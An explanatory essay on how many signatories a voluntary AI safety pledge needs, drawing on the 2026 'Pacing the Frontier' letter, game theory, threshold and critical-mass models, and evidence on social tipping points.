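# How many signatories a voluntary AI safety pledge needs, and how to find them

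## What a pledge can change, and what "enough signatories" means

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise by a person or a company to take some precaution in building artificial intelligence, or to avoid some use of it, when no law requires them to. Open letters and joint statements are similar, but their signatories express a view or make a request without promising anything. Organisers of either kind have to judge how many names are enough, and readers have to interpret the number.

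*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, shows the difficulty. In it, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models, most of them from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case the world ever needs them. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the evening of the launch, signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a tally by Andrew Trask reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Whether that is enough depends on what the signatures were for.

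### What a signature costs

A statement of belief is the easiest thing to sign, because signers take on no duty, though they risk some damage to their reputation. One example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

A request to government, like *Pacing the Frontier*, is a little harder to sign, because the signer takes a side on policy. How much harder depends on the employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. Signing was therefore probably harder for an engineer at Meta than for one at Anthropic. The launch list had 533 people from Anthropic and 62 from Meta, though the two workforces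 may also differ in what they believe.

Keeping a personal promise to act can mean losing a job for one signatory and giving up nothing for another, even when both sign the same pledge. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge whose signatories promised not to participate in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A signatory at a defence contractor might have to refuse an assignment or resign, while one who studies protein folding gives up nothing.

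One signature on a company commitment covers thousands of staff, and keeping the commitment takes money and time and may delay a product. The Trump administration's AI accord is an example. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year.

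Signing one kind of statement can demand far more than signing another, so a signature count for one is a poor guide to another. Organisers can also get more signatures by using milder wording. *Pacing the Frontier* used "pace" where others had written "pause", requested preparation but no present slowdown, and left the most extreme dangers unnamed. thezvi praised this as close to the best available compromise between what a letter can say and who will sign it. The drawback is that people with quite different views end up on one list, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* showed from the signatories' own comments. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the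 current pace was dangerous yet. Each counts as one signature, and the total of 1,134 doesn't show how many signatories would promise to slow anything down.

### Who the signatures are meant to move

A list of names can persuade an outside audience, change what the signatories do, or change what their colleagues consider normal. Each effect has its own threshold, and the July list met the first much more convincingly than the others.

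Politicians and journalists notice who signed and how many rival firms the signatories work for, but they rarely work out percentages. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that agreement among staff of such bitter competitors was striking. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. The 1,134 signatories were more than enough to get politicians' and journalists' attention, and half as many would probably have done as well if the chief scientists had still signed.

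Winning the argument is harder, and more names do not always help. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies whose leaders had signed, "They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Catalini's objection would be as strong against 5,000 signatures as against 1,134, and Sinofsky's gets stronger with every chief executive who joins. Some later events that look like results of the letter may not be. In September 2026 legislators from several US states called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification. It is unclear how much the letter contributed, since in the California State Senate press release the legislators cited the alarming behaviour of AI models as their reason.

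The second effect is a change in what signatories do. The relevant number here is how many people would have to withhold their work before an employer changed course. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask its signatories to withhold any work, so none of them count toward this number, and none would even if every employee signed. In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the US military, and their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft then took it over. The protest helped change one employer's conduct, but it was too small, or in too few companies, to stop the activity.

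The third effect is on people who have not signed. They look mostly at those around them, so the local share of signatories matters most. If signatories at 4% were spread evenly, a team of 25 would contain one, and the other 24 could easily attribute that signature to a colleague's personal enthusiasm. Signatories are surely not spread evenly. Some safety teams may have signed almost to a person, which would make signing normal there but barely visible to other teams in the same building. One later episode hints at a climate in which employees could speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed in July, resigned in September with a public warning about the danger from AI, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within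 a decade at more than 10%. But Hubinger had also signed in July, so his support for Coxon is weak evidence about the people who had not signed.

### When numbers reassure, and when they cannot

The people a pledge is meant to influence often face a collective action problem, in which they would all do better if everyone held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes this problem among AI companies. Each week that a company waits, its rivals can release something better and take its customers, investors and best researchers. So no company wants to go first, even if all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

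Two quite different situations fit that description. In the example below, two companies, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff is listed first.

**Assurance game**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
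| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only difference between the two tables is that the 3s and 4s have changed places. In both, mutual restraint beats a mutual race, and restraint alone is the worst outcome. In the assurance game, a company that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too (4 against 3). In the prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to race whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0).

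Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. Evidence that others will join can therefore change A's decision even if A's values stay the same and nobody pays A. The same reasoning applies to more than two parties. Each has a participation threshold, which is the number or share of others who must take part before it will.

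In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives restraint an expected payoff of 3*p* and racing 2*p* + 2. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no number of signatories gives A a reason to hold back unless the payoffs change. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would change them enough. Racing would then bring 2.5 against a restrained rival and 0.5 against a racing one, compared with 3 and 0 for restraint. The dilemma would become an assurance game, in which reassurance about the number of signatories could again persuade A to hold back.

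The two tables differ in how a company would behave if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. AI companies have never been in that position, so their conduct so far is little evidence of which table describes them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* chose the second table on the ground that everyone may be safer slowing together while any lab that slows alone risks defeat, but that is true of both tables. OpenAI's safety framework, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, also fits either table.

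The signatories' comments lean towards the assurance game. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does," in one of several remarks included in the copy of the launch list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Dylan Moore of OpenAI was warier. He wanted any slowdown to be enforceable and designed so that countries outside it could not gain an advantage, which suggests he expects the other side to race regardless. His colleague Alex Zhao thought coordination among American labs was feasible and saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. He may well be right that relations among American labs and relations with China are different games. These comments are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains by persuading its rivals that it would hold back if they did.

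The game may also change over time. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause today gives competitors roughly a month's lead, but that once AI systems do all AI research, the same pause could give them several months' worth of progress. If the payoff for restraining alone in the assurance table falls from 0 to −4, A must be 86% sure that B will restrain, up from 67%. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to anything above 4, the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So if Rodriguez is right, a pledge that currently needs only reassurance may come to need enforcement.

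AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends what labs should do when a safety measure would be costly and ineffective for one lab to adopt alone. Each lab should promise to adopt the measure if it is assured that all the other frontier labs will too, and should explain what would count as assurance. This nearly solves the problem for companies in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it works only if no company can back out after the others have adopted the measure.

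### Silence and what people make of it

Reassurance also requires that people can see what others think, and at work they often cannot. Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or career pressure. It tends to produce pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anyone lying, when people say nothing and their colleagues take the silence for disagreement.

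Suppose seven people on a team of ten are sympathisers, meaning they privately agree with a pledge. Each would sign if at least four others agreed. Because nobody speaks up, each guesses that only one or two others agree and stays quiet, which keeps everyone else's guess low. An anonymous poll showing seven in favour would lead all seven to sign. But if each already knows about the other six and keeps quiet because the manager punishes people who sign, they would learn nothing new from a poll and would need anonymity or protection.

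The organisers of AI letters have often had the first problem in mind. In February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Center for AI Safety likewise meant its sentence on extinction to create common knowledge, where everyone knows how many people are concerned and knows that everyone else knows it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing in July. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, went further and wrote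 that coordination becomes possible when people in China, the US and the various labs all see that the rest agree.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes first surveying staff at the leading labs to find out whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge. The pledge itself would come only after the survey.

The lists give only limited evidence of how much preference falsification there is among AI staff. Of the 1,134 people on the July launch list, 267, nearly a quarter, showed their employer but withheld their name, even though the request was mild and more than three quarters of the whole list worked at companies that had endorsed it. Some of the 267 may simply dislike publicity. Employees can also feel pressure to sign. When the chief executive has signed and the company has applauded, an employee with doubts may find it easier to sign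 than to explain why they didn't, so some Anthropic signatures may overstate conviction.

### Out of how many?

The percentage of employees who signed can vary twentyfold depending on which workforce is the denominator. Trask divided 199 signatories from Google by the 10,219 people LinkedIn showed at Google DeepMind, which gives 1.9%. Axios compared the Google signatures on the February letter with the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet. Dividing Trask's 199 by that number gives 0.1%. Neither figure is quite right, because most of Alphabet has nothing to do with building frontier models, and at least one Google signatory listed a job in the cloud business, outside Google DeepMind.

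The right base for the percentage depends on the effect the organiser wants. For a new norm, it is the people whose opinion an employee cares about, usually a team or a profession. For an outside audience, it is closer to the number of well-known figures in the field, and by that measure the July letter did far better than 4%, as thezvi noted. All staff is the easiest base to find, but it fits few purposes well. The launch list includes recruiters, an account executive and a content producer, whose support may matter inside the company but who could not delay a new model.

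If the aim is to make restraint happen, signatories should be measured against the number of people who can stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 employees, 1,000 are researchers and 40 are essential to a training run. A hundred signatories spread evenly across the staff would include 20 researchers and, on average, fewer than one of the 40. A different hundred, also 2% of staff, might include 30 of the 40, and only that group could delay a run.

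The July list includes people of this kind. At least five OpenAI signatories gave job titles in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a run, and one of them leads the company's pretraining systems. An organiser can't identify many more from titles, because many signatories gave only "Member of Technical Staff" or no title at all. To find the 40, the organiser would have to ask people inside each company which employees could delay a run and how quickly the company could replace them.

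## Modelling when signing spreads from person to person

A researcher who would sign a pledge alongside 300 colleagues may refuse to be the tenth to sign. How far signing spreads therefore depends on how many people agree with the pledge and how participation thresholds vary across the group.

### How thresholds add up

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modelled groups in which each member joins an action as soon as enough others have. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, including strikes and votes. Signing a pledge at work fits the model well, since an employer can punish one signatory more easily than 500.

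Granovetter took the thresholds as given and calculated where participation would settle. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share taking part at step t. At the next step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than r(t) takes part, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Participation stops changing when F(r) = r, which means that the share of people whose thresholds are met equals the share taking part.

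On a graph, the horizontal axis shows the share already taking part, and the curve F shows the share willing to take part at that level. The curve never falls, because someone who would join 20 others would also join 30. A 45-degree diagonal marks where the two shares are equal. Wherever the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing than have joined, so participation grows. Participation settles where the curve first drops to the diagonal. If the curve later climbs back above the diagonal, that crossing is a tipping point, above which participation grows on its own and below which it stalls or falls back.

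Granovetter's simplest case has 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still gets broken, but nobody is willing to be second. The riot ends with one participant, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker.

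Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so he repeated the calculation with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 25. When thresholds cluster tightly around 25, almost nobody is willing to start. As the standard deviation (a measure of spread) increases, the final number of participants rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. At that point only about two people in the hundred have a threshold of zero or below, but enough others have thresholds just above theirs that each group of joiners prompts more to join. Increasing the spread further slowly reduces the total, because more people have thresholds too high for even the whole crowd to meet.

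Suppose a survey finds that the average researcher would sign a pledge once a quarter of colleagues had. The organiser could end up with signatures from 6% of the staff or from almost all of them, depending on how individual researchers' thresholds are spread around that average.

Two groups drawn from the same population can also behave differently by chance. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 forming at random in a city whose residents have the evenly spaced thresholds of the first example. He calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and that another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, even though the city has the mix of thresholds that would lead everyone to riot. Similarly, part of the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's signature counts on *Pacing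 the Frontier* may come from how signing spread at each company rather than from a difference in what their employees believe.

### A laboratory of 1,000 researchers

The same arithmetic works for a pledge. The thresholds below are invented.

| Other signatories needed | Researchers | Total willing once that many have signed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 | 100 | 200 |
| 300 | 200 | 400 |
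| 350 | 300 | 700 |
| Would never sign | 300 | – |

The first 50 are the vanguard, who will sign whatever others do. Once they have signed, the 50 people who need 40 others sign too, which makes 100. The 100 people who need 90 then sign, which makes 200. The next group needs 300, so signing stops at 200, although 700 researchers would sign if enough others did.

The tipping point is 300 signatures. Of the researchers who haven't signed, 200 would do so only once 300 others had. If 100 of them signed early, the total would reach 300, the other 100 would follow, and the resulting 400 signatures would bring in the last 300. An organiser could try to recruit the first 100 directly, or could keep signatures private until enough had come in. But an outsider who sees only 200 names cannot tell this laboratory from one in which the other 800 researchers reject the pledge.

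Losing a few early signatories can greatly reduce the final total. If ten of the vanguard are away when the pledge circulates, the number of signatures grows from 40 to 90 to 190, ten fewer than if everyone had been there. If eleven are away, the next group holds back and the pledge ends with only the 39 people who signed at first.

It also matters whether people respond to the number of signatories or to the share of colleagues who have signed. Suppose the laboratory hires 500 people who ignore the pledge. A researcher who will sign after 300 others do is no further from signing, but one who is waiting for 30% of colleagues now needs 450 signatories. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the second researcher treats non-signers as pressure not to sign.

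The stall at 200 follows from assuming that everyone keeps strictly to their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption in computer simulations, where a person's chance of joining rose smoothly as participation approached their threshold and people could drop out again. They started from Granovetter's critical case, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With strict thresholds, only about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation, because small gaps between thresholds stopped the others. When randomness made people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, groups of 100 reached full participation within about 25 rounds and groups of 1,000 within about ten, but the outcomes for groups of ten remained unpredictable.

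Randomness could rescue the 1,000-researcher pledge if there is enough of it. At the level used in those simulations, a researcher who is ten percentage points short of their threshold has about a 12% chance of signing in any round, and the expected total for the table above passes 300 in the fourth round. If the chance is 0.7% instead, the total stays at about 200. Macy and Evtushenko chose their level to test the model rather than estimating it from real behaviour, and signing a controversial pledge is probably more deliberate than joining a crowd. In the simulation, people who join early by chance usually drop out again, but if names stay on a published list, even rare early signatures could add up. This is a reason to keep a list open after the first rush.

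### Why hidden support surfaces suddenly

In Granovetter's basic model, people respond to participation they can see. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people have to guess at each other's support, and why a government can look secure until just before it falls.

In Kuran's model, each person weighs reputation against integrity. They disregard the effect of their own choice on the outcome, because one voice among so many hardly matters. Let S be the share of people they expect to back change in public, and let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly they want change in private. With the letters simplified, a person backs change publicly when

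C(S) + N(x) > Q(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

C is the reputational reward for siding with change, and Q is the reward for siding with the status quo. Each grows with the support that side is expected to have. N is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's real one. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so the people who want change most are the first to say so. Until then they misrepresent their views in public, which is called preference falsification.

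Because S is an expectation, a change in belief alone can start the process. Suppose the 1,000 researchers are deciding whether to sign an unpublished list. If they all expect 300 signatures, 400 will sign, and the total will rise to 700 once that news gets out. If they all expect 250, only 200 will sign, fewer than they expected.

Kuran drew several imaginary societies in which nobody publicly opposes the government. In one, silence is the only stable outcome. In another, opposition would grow to 80% if people expected it to exceed 50%. In a third, it would grow to 100% if they expected it to exceed 20%. An observer would see the same unanimous support in all of them. Kuran measured the potential for sudden change as the size of the possible jump minus the push needed to start it. The second society scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the third scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The laboratory scores 0.5 − 0.1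 = 0.4, because a push of 100 signatures out of a possible 1,000 would add 500.

Private opinion can change a lot without changing the number of signatures. If 100 of the researchers who would never sign came to support the pledge, but wanted 350 others to sign first, the count would stay at 200. In Kuran's model, a shift in private views can make a sudden change possible but cannot start one. Starting one takes a change in people's expectations or in the rewards and penalties for speaking up.

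That trigger may have little to do with the underlying grievance. According to Kuran, the trigger in France before 1789 and Iran before 1979 was largely a loosening of repression. In Petrograd in February 1917, food queues, a lockout of 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers looking for distraction and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets on the same day. The experienced regiments were at the front, their replacements fell apart when they met the crowds, and the monarchy fell within four days.

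Well-placed observers did not foresee the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive. In principle, anyone could have discovered the hidden opposition by polling people confidentially. Kuran argues that nobody did because a poll takes time and money, while most of its benefits go to other people.

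The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Kuran chose to study only revolutions that took the world by surprise, so his cases cannot show how often widespread private discontent leads to nothing. Some of his evidence of hidden opposition in Iran comes from accounts given after the revolution, when, as he notes, people had reason to exaggerate how early they changed sides. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulations to examine which conditions make such cascades more or less likely, but simulations cannot show how often real discontent failed to produce a revolt.

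The main difficulty for a pledge organiser is that a laboratory full of silent sympathisers looks just like one with none. Kuran thought leaders could manage without an exact count, much as an entrepreneur launches a product on a hunch and learns the demand from sales. This comparison leaves out the risk that launching a pledge with few names will persuade sympathisers that they are more isolated than they are.

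### What each extra contribution is worth

Thresholds describe when people join but not what their joining achieves. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell built their theory of critical mass around that second question. They used "critical mass" to mean the small part of a group that makes large contributions while most people do little or nothing.

*A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) illustrates decelerating and accelerating returns with residents phoning city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, the third to 80%, and the next three to 85%, 88% and 90%. Returns are decelerating because each call adds less than the one before. In a poor district with little influence, 20 calls give a 1% chance, 40 calls 10%, and 60 calls 90%. Returns there are accelerating,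 since for most of that range each call adds more than the ones before it.

A resident gains by calling if the added chance of a repair, multiplied by what the repair is worth to them, exceeds the cost of calling. Suppose a call takes $1 worth of a resident's time and the repair is worth $50 to each of them. In the middle-class district, the first call is worth $20 to the caller, the fifth $1.50 and the sixth exactly $1, so five or six people call and the rest rely on them. In the poor district, each of the first 20 calls is worth only two and a half cents, so nobody calls, even though each call from the 41st to the 60th would be worth $2.

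A pledge can have accelerating or decelerating returns to additional signatories, depending on its purpose. A pledge meant to attract public attention has decelerating returns, since later names add little once well-known people have signed. A pledge to withhold work probably has accelerating returns, at least at first. If a few engineers refuse to work on a training run, the company can reassign their tasks, and refusals begin to matter only when it runs out of replacements.

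Whether returns accelerate or decelerate affects how people respond to each other's participation. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell report later work by the sociologist Heckathorn that linked accelerating returns to assurance games and decelerating returns to the game of chicken. In chicken, each person would rather somebody else contributed but would contribute if nobody else did. Oliver and Marwell also object to the common use of "critical mass" to mean any threshold. That use fits only accelerating returns, where early contributors make it worthwhile for others to follow. When returns decelerate, early contributors often do the job themselves and everyone else benefits without contributing.

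The thousandth person to sign an open letter takes less risk than the tenth, but also adds less to it. People may therefore keep signing long after each new name has stopped making much difference, because signing has become easy. Signing may also stall early if sympathisers decide that the famous signatories have already made the point.

The theory also explains how a few people can replace many. In another example from Oliver and colleagues, 1,000 homeowners will each lose $20,000 if their local school closes, and $100,000 in legal fees would keep it open. No homeowner would gain by paying the whole bill. But a developer who owns 50 of the houses would lose $1 million if the school closed, and so would come out $900,000 ahead by paying the whole bill. The average loss per house is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether someone would gain by paying.

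With accelerating returns, someone with fewer resources may still contribute first if others will follow. Jones, a homeowner in the example, could lose $30,000 and has $10,000 to spend. His money alone would raise the chance of saving the school by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him, so he would lose $9,532 by contributing. But if his contribution led others to put in the remaining $90,000, he would gain $20,000. An agreement under which nobody pays unless everyone does would also assure him that he wouldn't be paying alone.

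*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that when the cost of a shared benefit depends little on how many people enjoy it, a larger group is more likely to provide that benefit, because the group is more likely to contain enough people with both a strong interest and ample resources. An open letter takes about as much work to write for a company of 500 as for one of 5,000, and the larger company probably has more people whose names or skills carry weight.

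In an AI company, the relevant resources might be public standing, authority over computing power, or knowledge that the employer can't quickly replace. It helps if the people who have them also care about the pledge. In simulations with decelerating returns, Oliver and colleagues found that total contributions were two to three times as large when the most interested people also had the most resources as when everyone had equal resources. If a pledge is popular with junior staff and unpopular with the people who run training, interest is concentrated among those with fewer resources.

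The critical mass calculations assume that everyone knows what others have contributed and how much each further contribution would achieve. A homeowner can get a lawyer's estimate of that effect, but an engineer is unlikely to know how many refusals would delay a training run, and may not find out until after refusing.

### Testing the models

Organisers almost never observe thresholds. Granovetter acknowledged that they are hard to measure before people act, and suggested inferring them afterwards from the order in which people joined. Someone who joined after 40 others would be assigned a threshold of 40. He warned that imperfect information and chance events would distort the result. For example, a pledge's 500th signatory may have been willing to sign from the start but opened the email late. Outsiders often can't see the order because most names appear together, as they did when the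 July letter launched.

Granovetter's article describes one field test, from David Dozier's 1977 doctoral dissertation. Dozier used records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning, if she did. From 18 of the villages, he estimated how women's thresholds related to their personal characteristics, and he used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than standard statistical methods. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to perfect. Granovetter cautioned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance and were too closely tied to the thresholds to explain them. The test is encouraging about the model's structure, but Dozier made his predictions after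 the adoptions had happened.

People may also act at the same time without influencing one another. In an example Granovetter borrowed from Max Weber, everyone on a street opens an umbrella because it has started to rain. An alarming incident, or an employer's endorsement of a letter, could similarly produce a burst of signatures. That burst would look the same in the signature count as one that spread from colleague to colleague. Experiments on tipping shares can tell the two apart by controlling what each participant sees, which nobody can do inside a working company.

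Thresholds also shift with events. Granovetter treats a threshold as belonging to a person in a particular situation, and gives the arrival of police at a riot as something that would change it. Their arrival makes joining riskier for most people but may make it more attractive to those with strong convictions. The dismissal of a signatory could divide a laboratory's staff in the same way. In the 1,000-researcher example, if management credibly promised not to retaliate, the 200 people who needed 300 others to sign first might need only 200. They would then sign, bringing the total to 400, and the last 300 would follow, without anyone changing their mind about AI. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July letter, thresholds inferred from it would probably be too low for a pledge that those companies opposed.

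People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter gave the example of a person who will join once half of a crowd has. If 48 out of 100 people have joined, this person would hold back if everyone counted equally. But the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. The weighted share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Friendships can raise or lower the total number who join. In simulations of the crowd that had stalled at one rioter, they rarely raised the number above five or ten. In the crowd where all 100 would otherwise have rioted, they usually broke the chain, and the most common result was a single rioter.

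Departments can have a similar effect on a pledge. Suppose signing in the 1,000-person laboratory has stalled at 200, and half of those signatures come from one department of 200 people. Researchers who were waiting for 300 or 350 signatures across the laboratory now wait for 30% or 35% of their own department to sign. Half of the first department has already signed, so all the researchers there who were waiting for those numbers sign too. If there are 65 of them, the laboratory's total rises to 265. In the rest of the laboratory, only 100 of 800 people (12.5%) have signed, so nobody else joins. An organiser watching only the overall count would see signing pick up again and could easily expect it to continue.

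## Checking the 10%, 25% and 3.5% rules against the evidence

Campaigners often tell supporters that change follows once 10%, 25% or 3.5% of people support it. The 10% comes from a mathematical model of conversation, the 25% from an online game about naming a face, and the 3.5% from a count of uprisings against governments. *Pacing the Frontier*, with signatures from about 4% of staff at three companies, would meet only the 3.5% threshold. None of the three figures comes from anything like a workplace pledge, so an organiser needs to know what each one measures.

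### 10%: a model of people who never change their minds

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) simulates a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep it and drop the other. If not, the listener then holds both. Someone who holds only B can therefore switch to holding only A after hearing A twice in a row.

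Everyone starts with opinion B except a committed minority, who hold A and never change. Everyone eventually adopts A, because the minority can't be converted, but the time this takes depends on the minority's share of the population. If anyone can talk to anyone, the critical share is 9.79%. Above it, the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the population, but below it the time grows exponentially, so in a large population B lasts practically forever. The change is abrupt, with about 65% of the population still holding only B when the minority is just below the critical share.

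People in this model don't weigh gains and losses. Xie and colleagues say it suits opinions that people change easily or without deliberating, and they leave calculated decisions to switch for later work. The model also has nobody committed to B. They mention that the American civil-rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the US population, but that figure counts all African Americans rather than committed advocates, and one coincidence of dates barely tests the model.

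Other models give different numbers. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this research, reports tipping points between 10% and 40% when the strength of people's commitment varies. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) used a different model and could not confirm the 10% figure. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026), the group that has to be won over ranges from a small minority to almost half the population, depending on the model's settings.

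It also matters who the committed people are. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models a population in which some people communicate much more than others. When the most active communicators were the committed ones, the minority needed to change the consensus could be about a tenth as large as one chosen at random. Partisan divisions made change harder.

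### 25%: an experiment with planted minorities

The 25% figure comes from an experiment with people. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both partners gained 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw their partner's answer but never how popular a name was in the whole group. Every group soon settled on one name.

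The researchers had also planted confederates in each group. Once a name had caught on, the confederates all began typing a different one and kept to it until the end. They made up less than 25% of the members in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

In the five groups with smaller minorities, only 6% of the ordinary players on average were using the new name by the final round, and the few who had switched along the way had gone back to the old one. In the five groups with larger minorities, between 72% and 100% of ordinary players switched where the minority was 25% to 27%, and all of them switched where it was 31%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

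The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point for this game is between the two. Ten groups is a small sample, but the outcomes in all ten matched the predictions of the researchers' model.

The model in Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2018) assumes that each player uses whichever name they have heard most often in their most recent rounds. With a memory of 12 rounds, the model correctly predicted about 80% of players' choices and gives a tipping point of 24.2% in large groups. The tipping point falls to just over 10% with a memory of four rounds and rises to 40% with a memory of 100. A convention that people have followed for years should therefore be harder to overturn than one that is a few minutes old.

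Group size hardly affects the tipping point in the model, which stays at 24.2% from 1,000 people to 100,000. Small groups differ mainly because of rounding, since a group of 20 can contain four committed people (20%) or five (25%) but nothing in between. The number of rounds matters more. The experimental groups played about 45 on average, and in simulations of that length a minority between 25% and 30% sometimes had not finished converting the others.

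The players had no reason to prefer one name to another. When simulated players valued the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% was enough. When they valued the old name twice as much, a minority could still win, but it had to be larger. The article calls the increase for players who lean towards the old convention marginal, which can only be true if the preference is slight. Players with a 12-round memory and a twofold preference for the old name switch only after hearing the new one more than eight times out of 12, while neutral players switch after hearing it more than six times. For a large group, the tipping point is then about 43%. The same calculation gives 24.2% for neutral players, as in the original.

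The university publicised the study as *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, but the article warns that 25% is not a universal value. The figure comes from one game, in which the players had small stakes, short memories and no preference between the alternatives.

### What happens when leaving a norm is costly

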